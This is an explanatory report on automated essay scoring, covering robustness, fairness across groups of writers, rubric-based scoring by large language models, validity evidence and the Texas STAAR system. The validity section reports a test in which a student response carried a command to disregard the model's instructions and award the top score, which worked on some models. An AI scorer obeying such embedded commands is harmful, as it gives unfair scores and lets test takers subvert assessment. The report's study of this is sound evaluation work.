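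The stock phrase had a small effect on average, but its effect may have been larger for weak responses. With the phrase added, the standard deviation of the scores fell to 1.02, compared with about 1.15 for the two kinds of padding that had no effect. This suggests that low scores rose more than high ones.

Spelling errors had little effect on scores until the researchers had altered about 30% of all characters. At that point, the average score was 2.98 and the text was barely legible. Rewriting the responses at different reading levels also had a small effect, with the average score rising from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex.

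Walsh and Ivan count this insensitivity as a success because their test is meant to measure skills such as teamwork, not writing quality. In a writing test whose rubric covers spelling, the same result would be a clear case of overstability. Their study therefore shows that developers can build a scorer whose scores change little in response to surface errors and padding, but not that such a scorer can measure writing. Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, which administers the test, and they examined only their own system.

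Pairing responses with the wrong questions lowered the average score from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. A student who memorised a good answer about collaboration could therefore keep part of its score on a question about a different group's disagreement.

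## Are neural scorers equally accurate for different groups of writers?

Neural scorers, like feature-based programs, are often less accurate for some groups of writers than for others. A program can agree closely with human raters overall and still score one group's essays consistently higher or lower than the raters do. The affected groups and the direction of the difference vary from program to program.

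These errors reduce validity because first language, ethnicity and family income are not part of writing ability. Suppose a program scores Spanish speakers' essays half a point below sound human ratings but scores everyone else's correctly. A Spanish speaker who gets a 4 has then written a better essay than another applicant with a 4, and a university that compares applicants by score will unfairly reject some Spanish speakers.

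### How overall agreement hides a group difference

The usual measure of such an error is the standardized mean difference (SMD), calculated separately for each group:

SMD = (group's average machine score − group's average human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

Some researchers divide by a standard deviation that combines human and machine scores, which usually changes the result only slightly.

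Suppose group A wrote 900 essays and group B wrote 100. In both groups, the human scores range from 2 to 5 on a six-point scale, with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the program matches the human score on 80% of the essays, scores 10% one point too high and scores 10% one point too low. In group B, it matches the human score on half the essays and scores the other half one point too high.

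| | Group A | Group B | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 80% | 50% | 77% |
| SMD | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| QWK | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The error in group B lowers the overall QWK by only 0.01. Even group B's own QWK of 0.80 looks good, since two human raters averaged 0.75 on the ASAP essays. QWK also doesn't show that group B's scores are too high rather than too low.

### What e-rater did with essays from different countries

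An early test of e-rater had a similar result. *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (Burstein and Chodorow, 1999) compared e-rater's scores with human scores on 1,138 essays, most of them by native speakers of Arabic, Chinese or Spanish. The two scores were within a point of each other on 92% of the essays, and this rate did not differ significantly between language groups. But on one of the two writing tasks, human raters gave Spanish speakers an average of 4.07 and e-rater gave them 3.69, an SMD of −0.45. E-rater's average for Chinese speakers was 0.12 points higher than the raters'. Agreement within a point is a weak test here, because a program that gave every essay a 4 would have achieved 84%.

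The best-known case comes from the Graduate Record Examination. *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng) reports that e-rater met all of ETS's criteria for the test takers as a whole, but scored 4,005 essays from mainland China higher than human raters did. Those essays averaged 3.41 from e-rater and 2.96 from human raters, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.68. For the other countries and ethnic groups listed in the paper, the SMD on the same type of task was at most 0.09 in either direction.

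Language alone doesn't explain this, because Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014) found no such difference for writers from Taiwan in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*. They suggest that coaching schools in mainland China taught students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical text, which human raters mark down as off-topic but e-rater could not detect.

Ramineni and colleagues found that the essays from China were longer than average and scored higher for organization and vocabulary, but had more language errors. Five experts then rescored the essays on which e-rater and the human raters had disagreed most. The researchers concluded that e-rater gave too much credit for length and penalized errors too little.

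They also noticed that the raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. Suppose a rater never gives more than a 3 to an essay with serious language errors. If such an essay earns a 5 for organization and a 2 for accuracy, a program that averages the two gives it a 3.5, but the rater gives it at most a 3. When most writers are about equally good at both, the program and the rater rarely disagree, and the program looks accurate. They disagree often in a group with many well-organized but error-filled essays. In a later report on this work, *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) considered whether e-rater, the human scoring or both were at fault.

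### Nine scorers compared on accuracy and fairness

The e-rater studies don't show whether neural networks do better or worse. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) compared nine scorers on 20,626 essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays covered 12 writing tasks, and the data included each student's gender, race, economic status, disability status and whether the student was still learning English.

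Three of their seven measures were for accuracy: QWK, correlation and average absolute error. The other four were for fairness:

- Overall score accuracy (OSA) is the share of the variation in squared errors that group membership explains.
- Overall score difference (OSD) is the same share for signed errors, so it detects scores that are too high for one group and too low for another.
- Conditional score difference (CSD) is the extra share of the signed errors that group membership explains once the human score is known.
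- Mean absolute error difference (MAED) is the gap between two groups' average errors, in points.

CSD is needed because many programs give too few extreme scores. If a program moves every score a fifth of the way towards 3.5, a group that averages 4.5 loses 0.2 points on average and a group that averages 2.5 gains 0.2. OSD is then above zero, but CSD is zero because essays with equal ratings get equal scores. OSD also depends on group sizes. It is 0.10 in the example with groups A and B, but it would be 0.22 if each group had written half of the essays.

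The table gives the results for economic status, the attribute most often linked to errors. For OSA, OSD and CSD, it shows how many of the 12 tasks had a statistically significant difference. A negative MAED means larger errors for economically disadvantaged students.

| Scorer | QWK | OSA | OSD | CSD | MAED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on the same task** | | | | | |
| Support vector machine, all features | 0.733 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.006 |
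| SKIPFLOW | 0.739 | 10 | 10 | 2 | −0.312 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.004 |
| R²BERT | 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.027 |
| BERT, first three layers | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.005 |
| **Trained on other tasks** | | | | | |
| Support vector machine, general features | 0.744 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Ranking support vector machine | 0.579 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer | 0.680 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.020 |
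| Two-stage network (TDNN) | 0.450 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −0.009 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that traditional models with carefully engineered features have more potential than complex networks to be both accurate and fair. This conclusion applies only to cross-task scoring, where a support vector machine with features such as grammatical errors and readability had the highest QWK and almost no measurable bias. They suggest that the complex networks overfitted their training essays. TDNN has another weakness, because it trains an LSTM on the essays that a ranking model picks out as the best and worst on the new task, so the LSTM also learns from the ranking model's mistakes.

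BERT was the most accurate scorer on familiar tasks, and its average errors for the two economic groups were nearly equal. Yang and colleagues recommend it for such tasks. These results show little sign of a conflict between fairness and accuracy, though *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) says the two often conflict.

They also report that models trained on the same task were generally more biased than cross-task ones. Much of that difference comes from SKIPFLOW. Without it, the same-task models' average number of tasks with a significant OSD falls from 2.4 to 0.5, well below the cross-task average of 2.25, and their OSA count falls to zero. The difference in CSD remains. The two support vector machines that score essays directly had no significant CSD on any task, while the other three same-task networks each had it on three or four. This is some evidence for engineered features,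 but the effects were small, and CSD is measured as a share of a model's error, so the same gap between groups gives a more accurate model a higher CSD.

### Fine-tuned language models and first language

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, on 480 TOEFL essays and had it score 12,100 others on eight new tasks. The writers of those essays had 11 first languages, with 1,100 essays from each. The published ratings are only low, medium or high, and the model's score band matched the published rating for 78% of the essays, with a QWK of 0.70.

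QWK is a poor way to compare the language groups. The model put 76% of both Arabic and German speakers' essays in the right band, but its QWK was 0.69 for Arabic speakers and 0.53 for German speakers. Raters had put nearly all the German speakers' essays in the top two bands. When scores are that concentrated, less disagreement is expected by chance, so the same error rate lowers QWK more.

Gayed therefore compared essays within each ETS rating band. On average, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was 0.33 points among essays rated medium, 0.30 among those rated high and 0.21 among those rated low. Of the essays that ETS had rated low, the model rated 66% of the East Asian group's as low but only 48% of the European group's. It rated nearly all the others medium.

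The number of training essays from each language does not explain the pattern. Korean speakers wrote 56 of them and Spanish speakers wrote 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Chinese speakers wrote the most, 83, and also scored below average.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. European writers may have written better essays within each band, since a band covers several scores and the exact ratings are not public. Or the model may respond to sentence structure, typical errors or ways of organizing an essay that the rubric doesn't penalize. A rough calculation suggests that the first explanation doesn't account for the whole gap. If each region's ratings follow a bell curve that fits the published bands, the European group would average only 0.02 points higher within the low band and 0.09 within the medium band. Random rater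 error would widen these gaps, because a low rating is more likely to be a mistake in a group that usually writes well. If such error makes up a fifth of the variance in ratings, the expected gaps rise to about 0.11 and 0.17 points, roughly half of what Gayed found.

English learners in American schools may face similar errors. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that a traditional scorer and language models both differed from human raters on these students' essays, and that the traditional scorer differed more overall. In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), the models agreed with raters better than the human baseline, but the standardized mean differences (SMDs) for subgroups were larger than the researchers had expected. Marking argument components and language errors in the text appeared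 to reduce some of these differences.

### GPT-4o's scores for Asian American students

Group differences also occur when a language model scores essays without training on them. The Hechinger Report described an ETS experiment in which GPT-4o scored 13,121 student essays on a scale of 1 to 6. Its scores averaged about 0.9 points below human raters' scores for white, Black and Hispanic students, but 1.1 points below for Asian Americans. Older programs had sometimes given Asian students higher scores than human raters did.

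The extra deduction for Asian Americans may arise because GPT-4o rarely gives high scores. It gave a 6 to three essays, while the human raters gave a 6 to 732. The raters' average was 4.3 for Asian Americans, the highest of any group, and 3.7 for all students. GPT-4o's averages were 3.2 and 2.8. If its scores rose by two-thirds of a point for every point in the human score, regardless of the writer's group, that alone would produce the extra deduction. Comparing GPT-4o's scores across groups for essays with the same human score would test this. The same pattern should reduce the deduction for groups with lower human averages, so equal deductions for the other three groups don't prove that GPT-4o scored them alike.

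### Does the model infer who the writer is?

A scorer that receives only the essay might still infer the writer's background. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six tasks and asked it to guess each student's gender and whether the student was a native English speaker. In a separate session, they had it score the same essays.

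GPT-4o answered "uncertain" about gender for roughly nine essays in ten, but was right about 92% of the time when it did guess. It nearly always guessed the language background, with an average accuracy of 82%. However, 90% of the students were native speakers, and guessing "native" every time would have been more accurate on five of the six tasks. The exception was the task about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. GPT-4o was right 86% of the time on that task, compared with 75% for always guessing "native". Its guesses could still contain information on the other tasks, since a guesser that finds most of the few non-native writers can have lower overall accuracy if it also mislabels many native ones.

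Among essays where GPT-4o correctly guessed the writer's language background, non-native writers' scores were off by 0.21 points more than native writers' scores. There was little difference among the other essays. The non-native writers it identified correctly probably made the most visible language errors, and those errors could have affected both the guess and the score. The gap therefore does not establish that GPT-4o scored writers differently because it recognised them as non-native.

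A better test keeps the essay the same and changes only what the model is told about the writer. *Beyond the Score* (2026) did this with three language models and 652 pieces of writing by adolescents. Adding demographic information changed the scores and the criteria the models gave for them, which often gave more weight to formal structure and less to emotional depth or cultural expression. This shows that a stated identity can affect the models' scoring, but not that they infer a writer's identity from an ordinary essay and score it differently as a result.

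### Three causes, and what agreement can detect

The human ratings may themselves be biased. If raters score group B half a point too low because of its accent-like turns of phrase, a program trained on their ratings can learn the same bias. Its SMD for group B would then be zero, while a program that scored the group correctly would have an SMD of 0.5 and look unfair. Comparing a program's scores with those raters' scores cannot reveal this bias, however many groups researchers examine.

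Uneven training data is another cause. A model trained on few essays by a group may not have learned what distinguishes that group's good essays from its weak ones. Researchers can detect this by calculating agreement separately for each group. SMD can miss it because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment by Schaller and colleagues in which scorers trained only on essays by students of higher or lower cognitive ability showed no bias but were much less accurate for other students.

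A feature can also mean different things in different groups. Suppose an extra 100 words is associated with a rater score half a point higher in group A, but only a tenth of a point higher in group B, where many students memorise passages. If group A wrote 90% of the training essays and the groups are otherwise alike, a model that uses only length learns a weight of 0.46 points per 100 words. It then overscores a group B essay that is 200 words longer than average by 0.72 points. Balancing the groups in the training data lowers the weight to 0.30 and the error to 0.40 points, but the model now underscores an equally long group A essay by 0.40 points. More data from group B would not solve the problem unless the model had a feature that distinguished memorised text from developed ideas.

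Comparing scores with ratings group by group can reveal the effects of uneven data and of such features, but usually can't distinguish them. Retraining with more essays from the affected group helps, because an error that persists is more likely to come from the features. To detect bias in the ratings, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on them. *Validity of automated essay scores for elementary-age English language learners* (2024) compared how well automated and human scores predicted the results of 2,829 pupils in grades 3 to 5 on two other writing tests, one designed for English learners and one for all pupils. Those tests can also be biased.

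## What changes when a large language model scores from the rubric?

A fine-tuned scorer learns to predict ratings, so it also learns any bias that the raters share. A large language model can instead score essays from written instructions, which usually include the rubric, without training on any rated essays from the test. This makes it less likely to copy the habits of one group of raters. But the main reason to trust a trained scorer, that it reproduces ratings whose quality the testing programme has already checked, no longer applies.

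When large language models score essays from a rubric, their scores match human ratings closely in some studies and hardly at all in others. The models can also explain their scores in the rubric's terms, but it is unclear whether those explanations describe how they reached the scores.

### From predicting ratings to following instructions

The developer combines the instructions, the writing task, the rubric and the student's essay into one text, which the model continues one token at a time. When it reaches the score, the network computes a number for every possible next token, divides each number by the temperature (a setting the developer chooses), and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function.

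Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 0.5 for a 3, 0.4 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5. The program draws a token at random with these probabilities, so the essay gets a 3 on about half of its runs. At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At 0 the program always picks the most probable token, here the 3. Because the 4 is almost as probable as the 3 at a temperature of 1, a small change in the wording of the instructions could change the score to a 4.

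The network's weights come from general training on text and on following instructions. The text probably included marking guides and teachers' comments, so the model may have learned patterns of grading, but these may differ from how this test's raters score. Developers can still use the raters' scores by adding a few scored essays to the instructions or by fine-tuning the model on scored essays.

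Without that training, low agreement with raters becomes hard to interpret. In the earlier example of biased raters, an essay's quality (T) had a variance of 0.6, and the raters' shared bias (B) and random error (e) each had a variance of 0.2. Suppose an instructed model recovers T but adds a bias of its own, C, which also has a variance of 0.2 and is unrelated to the other parts. For this model, M = T + C, and

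- correlation with a rating = 0.6 / √(0.8 × 1) = 0.67
- correlation with T = 0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.87

The model trained on the biased ratings also correlated 0.87 with T, but it correlated 0.89 with ratings. The instructed model is just as valid, but it looks much worse because it correlates only 0.67 with ratings. A second instructed model that ignores the argument, shares the raters' bias and also has the bias C would correlate 0.67 with ratings too, but only 0.58 with T. Agreement with raters therefore can't distinguish the two instructed models.

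### What can replace the link to ratings?

Five researchers at ETS took up this problem. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, arrange the ways of scoring a written response from most to least transparent:

1. A trained human rater applies the rubric.
2. A model combines features that experts designed to represent the construct, as e-rater does.
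3. A model uses general features of the text, such as n-grams.
4. A model predicts ratings from a language model's latent representation of the response.
5. A language model scores the response from instructions.

The order makes most sense as a ranking of how much a testing programme can document, because human raters come first and a programme can document how it trained, tested and monitored them.

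Casabianca and colleagues rank scorers that use a latent representation above instructed models, although they are hardly easier to interpret. The higher ranking is because developers train these scorers to predict ratings. This creates a "chain of evidence" in which the programme first establishes that its ratings are sound and then that the model reproduces them. An instructed model has no such chain unless someone collects ratings and compares the model's scores with them.

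They therefore ask for more evidence when a programme uses an instructed model. The programme should justify its choice of model and record the exact instructions, any example essays and any fine-tuning. It should score the same responses repeatedly over time and report how much the variation lowers the reliability of students' scores. Experts should review responses at every score level and compare the model's stated reasons with the definition of the construct and, where possible, with their own annotations. The programme should also find out what it can about the model's training data and fairness tests of the model.

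Responses written to manipulate the model need a separate check. In one test, the response included a command to disregard the model's instructions and award the highest score, and this worked on some models.

Some of these requirements support validity only indirectly. A record of the instructions lets other people repeat the scoring, but the model may not have followed those instructions. The expert reviews are more informative but also expensive. Casabianca and colleagues warn that an off-the-shelf model may save a programme less money than hoped.

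They tried out their own scheme with GPT-4, using responses from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for people entering teacher training. GPT-4 received the question, the rubric and the response, with no scored examples, at a temperature of 0. These are the QWK values:

| Test | Responses | GPT-4 and human rater | e-rater and human rater | GPT-4 and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
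| Praxis Core | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

E-rater agreed with the human raters more closely than GPT-4 did on all three tests, as expected of a program built to predict human ratings. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 also avoided the ends of the scale. Its median score was one point above the human rating for responses rated 1, 2 or 3, and one point below for those rated 6.

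Some responses had a second human rating. On the TOEFL, GPT-4's scores correlated 0.79 with that second rating, while the two human ratings correlated only 0.70 with each other. On Praxis, the correlations were 0.53 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for the humans. The TOEFL result comes from 123 responses. In a larger TOEFL sample of 339, GPT-4's scores correlated 0.61 with the first rater's, so the 0.79 may be due in large part to which responses had two ratings.

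The scheme also revealed gaps in the evidence, since the researchers had not repeated the scoring at different times, examined unusual responses or compared groups of test takers. They judged the evidence too weak for GPT-4 to produce reported scores without e-rater or a human, and said they would keep e-rater. ETS owns e-rater and so has an interest in keeping it, but the agreement figures support the decision. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, so the results do not show what current models can do.

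### How much does agreement vary?

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey, covering 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. QWK values ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 in the 38 studies for which the survey recorded them, and correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91 in another 22. Results also varied widely within a single study, which combined several models, sets of instructions and datasets and reported QWK values from 0.03 to 0.59.

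Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported all of them. Their impression was that GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, that detailed rubrics and example essays seemed to help, and that agreement tended to be higher on public datasets such as ASAP than on ordinary classroom work, but they did not estimate these differences. Agreement may be higher on public datasets because the models' training data included those essays and their scores. The team also planned to record whether each study fine-tuned its model, but the papers were often unclear, so the range probably mixes prompted models with fine-tuned ones. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while only five used Claude and three used Gemini.

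*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and also found large differences. In March 2026, three models marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities without being given any marked examples. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best instructions for each model and tested the models on the other 608. The last row is an average weighted towards the models with smaller errors on the first fifth.

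| QWK with the university's mark | Cambridge | Manchester Metropolitan | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.609 | 0.282 | 0.345 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.493 | 0.334 | 0.409 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.484 | 0.318 | 0.378 |
| Weighted average of the three | 0.607 | 0.344 | 0.420 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. The gaps between models at Manchester and Nottingham could be partly due to chance, but the gap between Cambridge and Manchester is too large for that. The mix of high and low marks explains only about an eighth of the difference in average error between those two universities. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the marking. Each assignment had only one mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not tell whether the markers at Manchester were less consistent. The marks also depend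 on knowledge of psychology, which a test of writing ability would not measure.

Changing the instructions affected Gemini's accuracy more than GPT's. Corsi and colleagues wrote 27 versions of the instructions, combining three levels of rubric detail, three kinds of advice about the distribution of marks and three scoring procedures. Gemini's typical error (root mean square) ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks out of 100, while GPT's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5.

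The full rubric did not improve any model's accuracy. It increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks compared with no rubric, and it made almost no difference to Claude or GPT. The best instructions for Claude and Gemini contained no rubric, and the best ones for GPT contained only a short description of each grade. A model that marks equally well without the rubric may be applying a general notion of good student work rather than scoring from the rubric. However, Gemini's instructions did name the criteria, and all three models may already have known the conventions of British degree marking. Giving a model one rubric that counts spelling and another that ignores it would test more directly whether its scores follow the rubric.

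All three models also bunched their marks around 60. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. Random error in the human marks would cause some bunching even with a perfect model, because work with an unusually low mark has often been marked too harshly. But in earlier studies of university marking, two markers' marks for the same work mostly correlated between 0.47 and 0.93, and even at 0.47, a perfect model's marks would differ by 4.7 for the same 10-mark gap. The models gave first-class work (70 or more) 11.9 fewer marks than the human markers did on average, enough to put much of it in a lower class. Telling the models about the problem and asking them to use the full scale did not improve accuracy.

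The models' marks were also easier to predict than human marks from surface features of the writing. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features, including sentence complexity, vocabulary and length. Together with the university, these explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11% for human marks. Random error lowers the human figure, but even if half of the variation in human marks were random error, removing it would raise the figure only to about 22%. Sentence complexity and readability helped to predict the models' marks but had no detectable relation to the human marks.

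Research on short answers allows only a limited comparison with essay scoring, because short answers are mostly scored for content. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results on ten questions for schoolchildren. Scores from GPT-type models, which generate text, matched human raters' scores less closely than those from BERT-type models did. The difference was in the same direction in all seven versions of the analysis, but in four it could have been due to chance, and Hardy advises readers to trust only the direction of the effects. Reading comprehension questions were harder for the models to score than science questions, but questions on which human raters disagreed were not reliably harder.

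### Are several models better than one?

Averaging several scores reduces errors that differ from scorer to scorer. In the British study, the weighted average was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model at each university. Averaging can still help guard against choosing a worse model, since nobody knows in advance which will be best.

Corsi and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to shared errors. All three models were off in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors may be the marker's, because if a marker is too harsh on a good essay, three accurate models will all appear too generous. The bunching around 60 is harder to explain this way, and averaging can't remove it. Agreement among the models was also a poor guide to accuracy, since it was highest at Manchester, where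 the models agreed least with the human marks.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, November 2026) sounds much more favourable. It tested 15 models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on 631 German responses in economics and medicine. Two to five people had rated each response on mostly yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it reached a clear conclusion. The main test replaced one human rater with a model and checked whether agreement within the group fell. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as QWK does but works for any number of raters.

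For 91 of the 103 criteria, at least one combination of model and instructions could replace a human without lowering alpha. But the researchers picked the best combination for each criterion after seeing the results. They tried about 200 replacements per criterion, and only 14.6% of all replacements did not lower alpha. If each had an independent 14.6% chance of success, every criterion would almost certainly have had at least one success by luck alone. A school would have to choose its model before scoring, and the result for 91 criteria can't be used to predict how well that choice would work.

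Some of the human groups also had low agreement. On one economics task, the raters' alpha for whether a response reached a conclusion was 0.035, barely better than chance. A model whose ratings are little more than noise can join such a group without lowering its agreement. Baumartz and colleagues point out that low human agreement is easier to match, and that their test does not address whether a rating is correct. A model that was more accurate than the humans could fail the test.

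### Will the same essay get the same score again?

An instructed model may give the same essay different scores on different runs, even at a temperature of 0, whereas a regression formula always gives it the same score. Casabianca and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama model repeated its scores perfectly at that setting but GPT-4 did not. The operator of a commercial model controls its software and hardware, and small numerical differences between runs could change the result when two scores are almost equally likely.

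The newer models' marks varied little when they marked the same work repeatedly. Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times. The standard deviation of the repeated marks was 0.01 for Gemini, 0.05 for Claude and 0.73 for GPT, on a scale of 100. Small changes can still move an assignment near a boundary into a different degree class. Gemini placed 99% of the assignments in the same class on all five runs, but GPT did so for only 87%. Consistent marks can also be inaccurate, as Gemini's were off by an average of 8.6 at Manchester.

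A programme can average several runs to reduce random variation, but this doesn't help when the model changes. Companies update their models and eventually withdraw old versions, and a new version may mark more harshly than the last. In the British study, Gemini's marks at Cambridge were on average 1.1 below the human marks and Claude's were 4.2 below, so switching from Gemini to Claude would have lowered marks by about three on average. Two versions of one model might differ less, but the study did not compare versions.

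Testing programmes already face this problem with human raters, who can become harsher or more lenient from year to year. They deal with it by having raters rescore a fixed set of old responses. Casabianca and colleagues recommend doing the same with a language model in every scoring period. If the average score for the old responses drops, the scorer must be the cause, because the responses are the same. A programme that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can also keep the same version indefinitely.

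### Is a written rationale evidence of how the model scored?

An instructed model can produce a written explanation of its score, which neither e-rater's weights nor a latent representation provides. The explanation may describe the reasons in an essay as "minimally elaborated", as a rater might. If such explanations reflected what produced the score, they would be good evidence of construct representation.

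Casabianca and colleagues asked GPT-4 for reasons along with its scores, and content experts judged the reasons accurate for 65% of the responses they reviewed. The researchers also count the match between the reasons and the score level as some evidence that the scoring process was appropriate. That match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can write reasons to fit a score it chose on other grounds. For example, a model might give the letter about computers a 3 because it is short, and then fill in the rubric's description of a 3. The reasons would fit the score, and experts would find them accurate because the letter is thinly elaborated. Inaccurate reasons are more informative. If a model criticises an essay for lacking a conclusion that it has, either the score rests on a mistake or the explanation does not describe how the model scored the essay.

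A model generates each token from the text before it, so a rationale can influence the score only if the model writes it before the score. But the essay is still part of the input, and its length or vocabulary can affect the score without being mentioned in the rationale.

Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, compared seven models' rationales with a human rater's for 30 emails written in Chinese by American college students. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The researchers converted each rationale into a vector and measured similarity as the cosine between the model's vector and the rater's. For Claude and o1, the rationales were no more similar when the scores matched than when they differed by a point. Claude's average similarity was 0.57 when the scores matched and 0.62 when they differed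 by a point, and o1's was 0.60 and 0.61.

This could mean that the rationales have little to do with the scores, but the measure is too crude to establish that. Two comments on organization will have similar vectors even if one praises and the other criticizes. Hua and colleagues also removed common function words before the comparison, using a standard list that includes "not", so "not well organized" became "well organized". With only 30 emails, the small differences could also be due to chance.

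Other researchers have tested the quality of rationales. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) trained a small model to write rationales using those of a larger one. GPT-4o then compared 1,000 pairs and judged the small model's rationale at least as accurate as the larger model's in 67% of them. Accuracy here meant containing only correct information, so an accurate rationale could still have played no part in the scoring.

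Some evidence suggests that a model's explanations do not always match its scores. In the *Beyond Agreement* experiments, shuffling an essay's sentences lowered GPT-4's scores, but readers could seldom tell from GPT-4 Turbo's feedback that the sentences had been shuffled. Huang and colleagues warn that a model may give a plausible rationale without applying each criterion separately. Their experiments with internal directions support this warning, although those models had not been trained to follow instructions.

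Researchers could test directly whether a model's rationale affects its score. They could have the model write the rationale first, change "the reasons are poorly connected" to "the reasons are well connected", and let the model continue to the score. If the score stayed the same over many essays, that criticism would have had little influence on it. They could also connect the reasons in the essay without adding length, and check whether the criticism disappears and the score rises. If a model passed both tests, teachers would have much better grounds for treating its comments as advice on revision.

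## How do testing programmes use these models in practice?

Testing programmes that use a scoring model usually let it score most essays alone. People score the essays that the model learns from, and once it is in use they still score a share of the essays, partly to check the model and partly because some essays are too unusual for it or too close to the line between two scores. Texas has published a detailed account of such a system, and schools there have challenged tens of thousands of its scores.

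### Building the model

Texas tests reading and writing in grades 3 to 8 and in two high-school English courses as part of its STAAR examinations. In spring 2024, each of these tests had two short written answers and one essay. A reader gives the essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions. The reported score is the sum of two readers' points, so it runs from 0 to 6 for ideas and 0 to 4 for conventions.

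In Texas, students first answer each new question in a field test that doesn't affect their results, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). A committee of educators picks responses that are clear examples of each score. Human scorers study these, practise on others, and must pass a qualifying set before scoring. The scoring engine then learns from the human scores on the field-test responses. Each question has about 3,000 such responses, according to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional education centres.

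Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the engine, uses 70% of the scored responses to train its models, 15% to combine them and 15% to test the result. For each essay trait it trains two models, one to predict the first reader's score and the other to predict the second reader's. Each model produces a probability for every possible score, and the engine combines the two sets. Suppose that for ideas the first model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A total of 3 can arise as 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 or 3 + 0, so its probability is

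0.1 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0 × 0 = 0.43

No other total is as likely, so the essay gets a 3 out of 6.

### How much agreement is enough?

Before a model scores real tests, its developers compare its scores on the held-out responses with human scores. Many programmes use limits that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer proposed in 2012:

- QWK between the model and human raters should be at least 0.70.
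- That QWK should be less than 0.10 below the QWK between two human raters.
- The model's average score should differ from the raters' average by no more than 0.15 standard deviations.

A correlation of 0.70 means that one set of scores accounts for about half of the variation in the other. It is also a common minimum for agreement between human raters. The second limit matters on tasks that people score very consistently. If two raters reach 0.85, a model at 0.72 meets the first limit but is clearly worse than a second rater.

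The third limit is needed because QWK falls only a little when scores shift overall. Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.80 with the raters' and have the same spread, but are half a standard deviation too high on average. Its QWK is 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 1 + 0.5²), or 0.71. If the two raters agree at 0.80, this model passes both agreement limits even though it is far too lenient.

In its 2021 guidance, ETS kept 0.70 as a usual minimum but preferred to apply it to PRMSE, which corrects for random rater error. It also treated thresholds as part of a wider judgment instead of pass-or-fail rules. Above 0.95, a programme can use the model's scores more or less interchangeably with human ones. Below 0.70, the scores provide very limited evidence that the model measures what the rubric describes. Between those values, the right threshold depends on how much other evidence supports the scores, how the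 programme uses them and how much harm a flawed score could do.

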